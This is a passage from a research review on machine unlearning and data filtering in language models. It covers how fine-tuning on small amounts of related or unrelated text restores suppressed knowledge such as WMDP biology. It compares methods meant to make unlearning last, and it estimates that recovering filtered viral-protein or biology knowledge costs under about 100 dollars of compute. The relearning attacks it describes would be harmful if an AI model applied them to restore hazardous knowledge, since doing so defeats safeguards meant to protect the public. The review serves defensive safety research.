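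Sentence structure can't fully explain recovery, because the similarity scores don't fit. BLUR's texts scored between 0.18 and 0.23 for similarity to what the models had forgotten, no higher than the 0.23 of the same-topic set that recovered nothing on TOFU, yet several of them brought back a good deal. Hu and colleagues' German text is also hard to explain this way, since it shared a subject with the forgotten material but hardly any wording, and it worked almost as well as English. Forgotten knowledge can also return where no sentences are involved. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies the effect in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between items, and cites work on image classifiers in which fine-tuning on retained images alone restored most models' accuracy on the forgotten ones.

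Topic and structure may both matter because each affects how much a training step on one text changes the model's predictions on another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* has some direct evidence for this. In the unlearned models, the same-structure set pushed the weights in a direction much closer to that of the forgotten material than the same-topic set did. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which text on a related topic can revive deleted knowledge if training on it affects answers that contain the knowledge more strongly than answers that don't. The theory covers methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, but only for knowledge gained through fine-tuning, and most economic and institutional knowledge comes from pretraining.

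### Text with no connection to the subject

In a small 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned six versions of Llama 3 that had unlearned WMDP's biology. The training data was GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems that share neither topic nor vocabulary with biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. In the table, ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains the model to answer that it doesn't know. The recovery rates are calculated from the accuracies.

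| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Recovery rate | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

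All six scores rose, but the gain for gradient difference, in the last row, is weak evidence of recovered biology knowledge. Gradient difference had reduced the model to guessing on MMLU, the general exam, and fine-tuning repaired its performance on everything. The two NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their gains may reflect a change in which answer letter they preferred, and the gain for IDK-AP is small. The two RMU models are the clear cases, because their biology scores rose sharply while their MMLU scores fell slightly.

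Even there, a right answer does not always mean that the model has recovered the knowledge. The same project also tried to restore the RMU models by removing a direction from their activations, much as Łucki and colleagues had done. It then examined the explanations the models wrote for answers that had changed from wrong to right. The explanation supported the answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. The rest contradicted the answer or failed to support it.

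The recovered answers were only somewhat less trustworthy than the models' other correct answers. For questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, the explanation supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time, so much of the incoherence was damage from unlearning. A smaller check after the arithmetic fine-tuning found a similar pattern, but the person judging the answers knew which model had written them.

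*Beyond Forgetting* unlearned biology and cybersecurity together using variants of RMU, then fine-tuned the models on 5 to 1,000 samples. The models fully recovered the unlearned knowledge after training on a small number of samples from the forget set, or of harmless text from the same fields, but recovered none of it after training on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

The results most likely disagree because the Wikipedia articles came from Wikitext, which had also been the retain set. Unlearning had already trained the models to do well on Wikipedia and badly on biology, so training on more Wikipedia text would change them little. Arithmetic problems were not in the retain set, so training on them could disturb the suppression by accident. If so, the finding that irrelevant text is harmless may hold only for text that resembles the retain set.

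The format of the text may matter too. GSM8K consists of questions and answers, as WMDP does, while Wikitext is continuous prose. *Beyond Forgetting* also placed its biology samples after a request for a biology research article and its Wikipedia samples after a request for a Wikipedia article, so only the biology samples trained the model to respond to a request about the forgotten subject.

Another of its results suggests that text can be relevant without being on the same subject. In the version closest to standard RMU, five cybersecurity samples from the forget set raised accuracy on biology from 26.8% to 58.1%, a recovery rate of 84%. Five biology samples raised it only slightly further, to 59.0%. A single round of unlearning had suppressed both subjects, and undoing it for one seems to have undone it for the other. Similarly, if a developer removed economics, law and politics from a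 model in a single round, a few documents about contract law might bring back what the model knew about markets.

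## Why unlearned knowledge returns, and attempts to make unlearning last

A few documents can bring back a whole subject only if most of that subject is still in the weights. The repetitive wording of forget sets may explain some of the recovery, but researchers have also examined the models' internals for what unlearning leaves in place. Their explanations overlap considerably, and most have led to a method meant to make unlearning last. Several of these methods resist relearning that easily undoes RMU or NPO, though few have been tested against long fine-tuning.

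### A thin layer over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities intact and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Most unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so it could leave knowledge in the model and only hide it behind a wrapper.

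They worked with small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They made some by compiling a program into the weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one task, a model that could already count one letter in a string was fine-tuned to count another. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the fine-tuning data. If every string has three more b's than a's, for example, a model that can count a's can get every answer right by adding three, without learning to count b's.

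The wrappers were often confined to a few weights or neurons. Pruning these restored the original ability and removed the new one. A linear probe on the activations could still recover the answers the original model would have given. When an ability seemed lost, fine-tuning on a little of the pretraining data revived it within a few steps. Jain and colleagues found the same revival in language models trained on simple children's stories.

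These were tiny models learning new tasks, so the link to unlearning is indirect. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning more directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by behaviour alone, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model.

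A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as fast as the reference model. Since all three models behaved alike before the fine-tuning, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what was left in its weights. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Gradient ascent and NPO use losses that depend only on a model's outputs, so even if one of them reproduced the reference model's behaviour exactly, the knowledge could still be in the weights.

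### Representations that stay close to the original

If unlearning only hides knowledge, a model's activations should change less than its answers do. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured this with several tools. The most useful is based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. For each layer $i$, they locate the model's activations in the plane of the original model's two leading directions. With $p_i^0$ for the position before unlearning, $p_i$ for the position afterwards and $n$ for the number of layers, the mean PCA distance is

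$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|p_i - p_i^0\right\|.$$

They also used centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models represent the same inputs, and Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained Yi-6B to forget abstracts of research papers and samples of code. A single round of gradient ascent lowered its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to as little as 58.2%. But its kernel alignment with the original model stayed close to 1 at every layer, and its leading directions hardly moved. Fine-tuning on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy.

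Xu and colleagues then applied 100 unlearning requests to the model in a row, using gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Afterwards they fine-tuned it on all the unlearned text.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Mean PCA distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
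| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

The PCA distance clearly separates the second model, which recovers, from the third, which doesn't, while accuracy after unlearning barely distinguishes them. Some of the recovery could be new learning, because the relearning data was the forgotten text itself. But the second model's accuracy on the retain set also rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, almost exactly its original level, even though the relearning data contained none of the retain set. Most of the model's knowledge of the retain set had evidently survived unlearning.

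Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if it also ruins performance on the retain set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning undoes it. Forgetting was catastrophic but reversible in the first two models in the table, and catastrophic and irreversible in the third. In Yi-6B after a single request, it was reversible and did only modest damage. Developers want irreversible forgetting without the damage, but the main experiments never produced it, and even 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

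They did find one apparent example of irreversible forgetting, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. However, the method also did nontrivial damage, lowering accuracy on the retain set by 14 points. The relearning data included nothing from the forget set, which had been the most effective material in their other tests, so it would be premature to call this forgetting irreversible.

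Fine-tuning also restored knowledge that other attacks could not. In the models with catastrophic but reversible forgetting, adversarial prompts, prompts containing five examples from the forget set, and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) all failed. A developer who relied on these tests would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. However, these models had collapsed on almost everything, so their results are weak evidence that prompting would also fail on a model that still works normally.

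Xu and colleagues attribute reversible unlearning to small changes that add up near the output. A slight shift in the final layers can change which answer is most probable while leaving the earlier layers' representations almost intact. When the changes are large and spread over many layers, their effects compound, and brief fine-tuning cannot repair them. By this account, unlearning that is aggressive enough to last also severely damages the model.

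### A short distance in weight space

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, examined the weights of models after unlearning. They used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch, so that every test could have a proper reference model. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then made them unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose the most unusual pictures because a model can recognise an ordinary aeroplane whether or not it has seen that particular picture.

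The reference model recognised just under half of the unusual aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, brought the original model down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model's stayed at about 50%. The retain set therefore could not have taught the models to recognise these pictures, so the knowledge must have remained in their weights after unlearning.

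*Beyond Forgetting* found no such recovery in language models after training on more Wikipedia text, which had been their retain set. One likely reason is that the image classifiers' retain set still contained thousands of images of other aeroplanes, which made it more comparable to harmless biology text than to Wikipedia.

Siddiqui and colleagues found two measurements that helped predict which models would relearn. One is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The other is the accuracy of the models on the straight line between them,

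$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

If accuracy stays high along the whole path from the unlearned model back to the original, fine-tuning has no barrier to cross. The methods that failed worst had moved the weights only a short distance. One of them, SCRUB, produced a model with no barrier between it and the original, although there was a barrier between the reference model and the original.

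They built new methods on this finding. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set to repair the model. A second method adds a loss term that rewards distance from the original weights. A third creates a barrier between the original and unlearned models while keeping their weights close. It resisted relearning less well than the other two, so distance seems to matter more than the barrier.

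The relearning tests trained models for ten passes over the retain set together with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. Weight distortion and the distance term resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. Moving a network far in weight space doesn't guarantee that knowledge is removed, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connecting weights, can move it that far without changing what it computes. Adding noise probably works because it damages the stored information, and the distance is a sign of that damage.

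In the same experiments, Siddiqui and colleagues also tested TAR, an earlier method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reported that its safeguards could survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But adding TAR to models that had already unlearned the pictures gave no extra protection. This shows that training against simulated attacks doesn't always make unlearning last, though one failure in a different kind of network doesn't refute the results for language models.

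A short distance in weight space might also explain why quantisation sometimes restores knowledge in language models, although it did not in Xu and colleagues' collapsed models. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that unlearning can change a very large model's weights so little that rounding returns them to their old values, but quantisation restored no knowledge in their own small networks. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes the weight-space approach further by repeatedly blending a model's weights with new random ones. After enough rounds, the model would be indistinguishable from an untrained one.

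### Solutions that small updates undo

An unlearned model may also be unusually sensitive to small changes in its weights. Its loss on the forget set might be good where unlearning stopped but much worse a short step away. Researchers call such a solution sharp, and call a solution flat if the loss changes little nearby. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, found that one pass over 20 to 60 forget-set samples was enough to undo NPO, and proposed looking for flatter solutions.

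They adapted sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training technique. Let $L_{\text{forget}}$ be an unlearning loss that is low when the model has forgotten, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ the usual loss on the retain set. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\epsilon) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right].$$

The inner maximum looks for the change $\epsilon$, of size at most $\rho$, that brings back the most forgotten knowledge. It plays the part of someone trying to retrain the model. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights so that even this change does little, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Finding the exact worst change would be too slow, so sharpness-aware training approximates it with a single step:

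$$\epsilon \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\left\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\right\|}.$$

The training gradient for the forget set comes from the shifted weights $\theta+\epsilon$, which roughly doubles the work for that part of the loss.

$\rho$ covers only a small neighbourhood, and fine-tuning can move the weights beyond it. Lee and colleagues tested this in their language and arithmetic experiments by fine-tuning on the forget set for 40 and then 500 steps, at several learning rates. Sharpness-aware unlearning deteriorated significantly as the attacks grew stronger, as did RepNoise, which Deeb and Roger had already defeated by trying more learning rates. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) also found settings where knowledge returned despite sharpness-aware training. Sharpness-aware training slows relearning, which is useful against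 a handful of samples, but does not prevent it.

Sharpness-aware training normally makes a model less likely to memorise noise in its data. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* shows theoretically that the method loses this property while fitting the forget set. In the paper's experiments, it still outperformed ordinary gradient descent and relied less on the retain set.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* addresses ordinary later training rather than deliberate attacks. Its method, ILU, draws on invariant risk minimisation, a way of training models to find solutions that hold across different settings. ILU reduced recovery in the arithmetic experiment on Llama 3, but the RMU model still regained more than half of its lost accuracy.

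### Changes to the dominant components

Xiao and colleagues identify more specifically which changes fine-tuning reverses. In their principal component analysis of Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the forget set, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly moved the activations along the dominant components. Relearning reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, but left much more of the change along the minor components in place.

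For each component $v_k$, they measure the reversal by

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_0,\,v_k\rangle},$$

where $h_0$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations before unlearning, after it and after relearning. A value of 1 means that relearning has completely undone the change. In a simplified model of training, they derive

$$R_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. If relearning has undone 95% of the change along one component, it will have undone only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The second component would need a hundred times as many steps to catch up. The formula assumes that the relearning text varies along the same dominant components as the forgotten text, which may help explain why related text tends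 to work better than unrelated text.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. MCU was part of the combination that sharply reduced recovery in the T and V test, but the results for each part of that combination on WMDP's cybersecurity questions are less favorable to it. MLP breaking makes the outputs of certain sublayers orthogonal to their original values. CIR removes dominant components from the gradient instead of from the activations. The original model scored 57.6%, and the recovery rates are calculated from the accuracies.

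| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

MCU had little effect on its own, and CIR, which other researchers had introduced, made the largest difference. These results still support the explanation, since both techniques steer unlearning away from dominant components. But the retraining used only other facts from the same test, and the formula predicts that changes to minor components will also wear away if fine-tuning continues long enough. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the relearning gradients along minor components would cancel out. A much longer fine-tuning run could test this.

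Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, reach a similar idea from another direction. They keep the existing unlearning losses and change how training turns a gradient into an update. AdamW, the usual optimiser, scales each weight separately and ignores the matrix to which it belongs. Choi and colleagues treat the matrix as a whole. They decompose its gradient as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold the directions of change and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds their strengths, and then update the weights by

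$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^\top.$$

Leaving out $\Sigma$ gives every direction in the gradient the same step size $\eta$, so the strongest directions no longer dominate the update. The exact decomposition is too slow for a large model, so Choi and colleagues use three faster approximations. If Xiao and colleagues are right about dominant components, spreading the update more evenly should make it harder to reverse, but Choi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

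Choi and colleagues tested relearning on TOFU. They had models unlearn a tenth of the data, then trained them on a random tenth of that portion, about 40 questions and answers. They measured how much of an answer a model had to be given before it could complete the rest. Spectral updates left less of the forgotten material recoverable than AdamW did with gradient difference, NPO and RMU. NPO with spectral updates stayed close to the reference model throughout.

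The comparison with a reference model makes this good evidence on TOFU. But TOFU's facts come from brief fine-tuning, which probably makes them easier to remove. Choi and colleagues also applied spectral updates to knowledge from pretraining, including WMDP, where the updates improved forgetting and did less damage to general ability. They report relearning results only for TOFU, so it is unclear whether the updates also protect against relearning of pretraining knowledge.

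### Unlearning for longer with a gentler loss

*Unlearning That Lasts* attributes much of the difficulty to losses that damage a model before unlearning has gone far enough. Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with "No idea", while keeping its outputs on the retain set the same as before. It measures the gap between the current and desired probabilities by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

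$$\text{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a more common measure of how far apart two distributions are. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this one is bounded.

The Jensen-Shannon loss also produces smaller gradients at the start of unlearning. If the model initially gives the next word of "No idea" a probability of 1%, the ordinary Kullback-Leibler loss produces a gradient of size 1.98 on the outputs, close to its maximum of 2, while the Jensen-Shannon loss produces one of about 0.05. At this stage the retain loss has no gradient, because the model still matches its original outputs, so it does not counteract the damage from large early updates. Singh and colleagues found that the model never fully recovered from this damage. With the Jensen-Shannon loss,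 they could continue unlearning for 400 steps and keep the quality of the model's answers.

They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated topics, on the retain set and on part of the forget set. Little or none of the remaining forgotten knowledge came back, and quantising the model to 8 or 4 bits did not bring it back either. They asked each question in up to 15 wordings, with and without other questions and answers before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong.

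These results are hard to reconcile with the weight-space account. Singh and colleagues argue that their loss preserves general ability because it changes the model less, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that models close to the original relearned most easily. Teaching a model to reply "No idea" also resembles the refusal training that Łucki and colleagues undid with five examples. JensUn may succeed because it trains for longer, or because the relearning tests were too mild to find the knowledge that remained. The evidence for JensUn comes from its developers' own tests, and testing a wide range of learning rates would be an obvious next step.

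### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues avoid the question of what remains in the old weights by discarding them. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which only has to suppress the knowledge. They then train a new model from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities on unlabelled pretraining text. This is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller and cheaper models. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so knowledge that no longer affects those outputs has no obvious way to reach it.

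In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the new models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a reference model. Distillation gave less protection when the initial unlearning was worse. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the operations it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. Distilling the RMU model protected less against relearning than distilling the other model, but more than RMU alone.

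Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one only partly. Their method, called UNDO, mixes the unlearned weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Distillation then repairs the damaged model. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights are unchanged, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ none of the original weights remain. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair it. For Korean, $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

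This is also the best evidence that damaging a language model's weights can make unlearning last. UNDO resembles Siddiqui and colleagues' weight distortion, but it repairs the model by training it to copy an unlearned teacher instead of training it on the retain set. In the comparison where sharpness-aware unlearning deteriorated, UNDO with $\alpha = 0.6$ remained robust at both 40 and 500 steps. The test was demanding in content because the relearning data was the forget set itself, and the filtered model provided a proper control.

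The results on real-world knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and tried seven kinds of relearning on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 4.9%, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. They blame the limited repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The low $\alpha$ of 0.25 also left most of each weight in place. A developer with the original data and more computing power could probably do better.

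Five hundred steps is still short compared with the fine-tuning runs that researchers have used on filtered models. Distillation also copies any forbidden knowledge that the teacher still shows. That matters little for Korean, which is easy to recognise in a text, but a teacher that had unlearned economics might still reveal some economics when writing about history, shipping or steel prices.

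## How much training restores knowledge that was filtered out

A model that was never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for fine-tuning to bring out, so it has to learn the material for the first time, and five examples aren't enough to teach it a field. Researchers have measured how much text and computing this takes for biology, medicine and viral proteins, using models with between 8 million and 6.9 billion weights. Filtered models usually need far more fine-tuning than unlearned ones, but it still takes little computing.

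### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest fine-tuning test described here on a filtered language model. They pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. They made the filter's list of about 6,000 terms by having another language model pick out key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set.

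The two main filtered models differ only in how their data was filtered in the final stage of training. For the first 500 billion tokens, both filters removed every document with at least two listed terms, without using the classifier. In the final stage, the strong filter kept this rule and removed 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter also ran the flagged documents through the classifier, which kept some of them, so it removed only 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

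Before fine-tuning, the filtered models scored at chance on the cloze test. On the stricter multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models with circuit breaking. The strong filter slightly lowered scores on the general MMLU exam, while the weak filter had almost no effect on them.

The researchers then trained each model on the forget set for two passes, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. This is a hard test because the papers in the forget set cover the same material as WMDP's questions. They ran this training four times per model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank fine-tuning.

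Training raised accuracy in every model. With circuit breaking, accuracy returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training, while the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. O'Brien and colleagues count a model as resistant if it stays below the unfiltered model, so a model that was "resistant for 10,000 steps" had not fully recovered by then but may have regained a good deal of knowledge. They don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training text.

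Some of the rise in test scores may not reflect knowledge of biology. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology documents to the final stage of pretraining. The models then learned slightly more slowly from the real papers, but the false documents often raised their test scores. Since false documents shouldn't teach correct answers, the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the questions. Training on real papers could have the same effect.

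Fine-tuning on ordinary text gave a much clearer result. With the same settings, training on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The RMU models in *Beyond Forgetting* also resisted relearning from Wikipedia text, but they were trained on at most 1,000 samples, which may explain why they did better than circuit breaking. The filtered models' stability is the strongest argument for filtering if a company only wants to fine-tune a model on its own records and those records don't cover the missing subject.

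### Removing medicine one token at a time

Rathi and Radford found medical tokens in about 77% of the educational web pages they used for training, and in 37% of the pages more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, and only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Economics is probably spread even more widely, since prices, firms and laws come up in writing about almost everything.

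Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and increased the amount of text in proportion to the size of the model. To measure what filtering achieved, they asked how little computing an ordinary model would need to be equally bad at medicine. They first plotted the loss of unfiltered models on medical text against the computing used to train them, which roughly follows a power law:

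$$L_b(C) \propto C^{-\alpha}.$$

Suppose a filtered model used an amount of computing $C_f$ and ended with a loss of $L_f$ on medical text. They read off the amount $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model would have had the same loss. The slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f.$$

For the largest models, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, while removing whole documents caused a slowdown of around 30 times. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

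The differences in loss are much smaller than these slowdowns, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. If $\alpha$ were 0.05 (an invented value), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher than the ordinary model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher. But the effect also appeared in tests that don't use loss. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and a filtered model's free-form answers included the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

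The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how much knowledge a model lacks before retraining, not how much training is needed to restore it. To measure the training needed, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical research articles until each matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. The model with loss masking, which processed medical tokens during training without learning to predict them, needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

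The small gap of 1.5 between document filtering and RMU unlearning depends on where the test stops. The RMU model's loss fell steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. The gap would probably be larger if the test stopped once a model had regained most of the medical knowledge, rather than when it matched the unfiltered model exactly.

Token filtering also depends on accurate labels and on starting early in pretraining. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Filtering that started 40% of the way through pretraining was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but this also makes the model worse at everything else, and it takes a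 larger model to make up for that.

### What recovery costs in dollars

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much training it takes to restore filtered knowledge. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids instead of words, learning to fill in hidden amino acids. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and any closely related non-viral proteins, together 4.77% of the sequences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins.

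Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered when it first matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Recovery took the most fine-tuning for the 3-billion-weight model on the prediction task it was trained for.

Their cost estimate starts from a standard rule of thumb, which says that training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For the whole fine-tuning run, this gives

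$$6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times (1.31 \times 10^9) \approx 24 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Maiwald and colleagues add a small term for attention, the part of the network that relates different positions in a sequence, and also arrive at a maximum of $24 \times 10^{18}$. An H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI, can do up to $989 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second. They assume that training achieves 34% of this, so the run takes

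$$\frac{24 \times 10^{18}}{0.34 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 71{,}400 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 20 hours on one chip. At 4 US dollars an hour, the bill is about 79 dollars.

That is an upper limit, because this model was tested at only four points during fine-tuning and caught up somewhere between the last two, at a cost of between 47 and 79 dollars. The ability to predict the effects of mutations returned sooner, after at most $7.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which would cost about 23 dollars at the same rate. Fine-tuning also made the model with 650 million weights slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, although this loss was less than a tenth of the gap that fine-tuning had closed.

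Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues' four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200s, a more recent Nvidia chip, which is 34 chip-hours in total, or 8.5 per run. Maiwald and colleagues allow 10 hours for a run that changes every weight, which costs 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. The rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about $12.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or roughly 10 hours on an H100, which would cost 42 dollars.

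This estimate assumes that the run was long enough. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as sufficient to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models had not caught up by then, so 50 dollars pays for only a partial recovery. A run ten times as long would still be cheap, at about 500 dollars, but nobody has shown that repeating the same papers for that long would close the gap.

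### Ten times harder and still cheap

O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than an order of magnitude more resistant than earlier safeguards, but restoring the filtered knowledge can still be inexpensive. They report that several hundred training steps or fewer were consistently enough to undo the earlier methods. At 50 dollars for 10,000 steps, 300 steps cost 1.50 dollars, so filtering can raise the cost more than 30 times and still leave it at about 50 dollars.

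O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and skill to run a few thousand more. Recovery also took only 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining, so someone who obtains a filtered model still saves nearly all the cost of training one.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, which they think could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert work. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to get than WMDP's harmless substitute. If so, computing is a small part of the total cost, and the estimate of under $100 applies only to someone who already has the papers.

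How much protection filtering gives depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Anyone can also get the textbooks, newspapers, statutes and company reports that contain economic and institutional knowledge. To prevent relearning, a developer who filtered them out would rely mostly on the cost of computing and on keeping people from fine-tuning the model.

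Fine-tuning on permitted data can also improve a filtered model's performance on the missing subject. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, then tested it on viral ones. The correlation between its predictions and the measurements rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, even though the fine-tuning data included no viral proteins. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, and its final correlation was 0.091 higher than the filtered model's. The filtered model had learned more about the task in general but still lacked what it would have learned from viral proteins.

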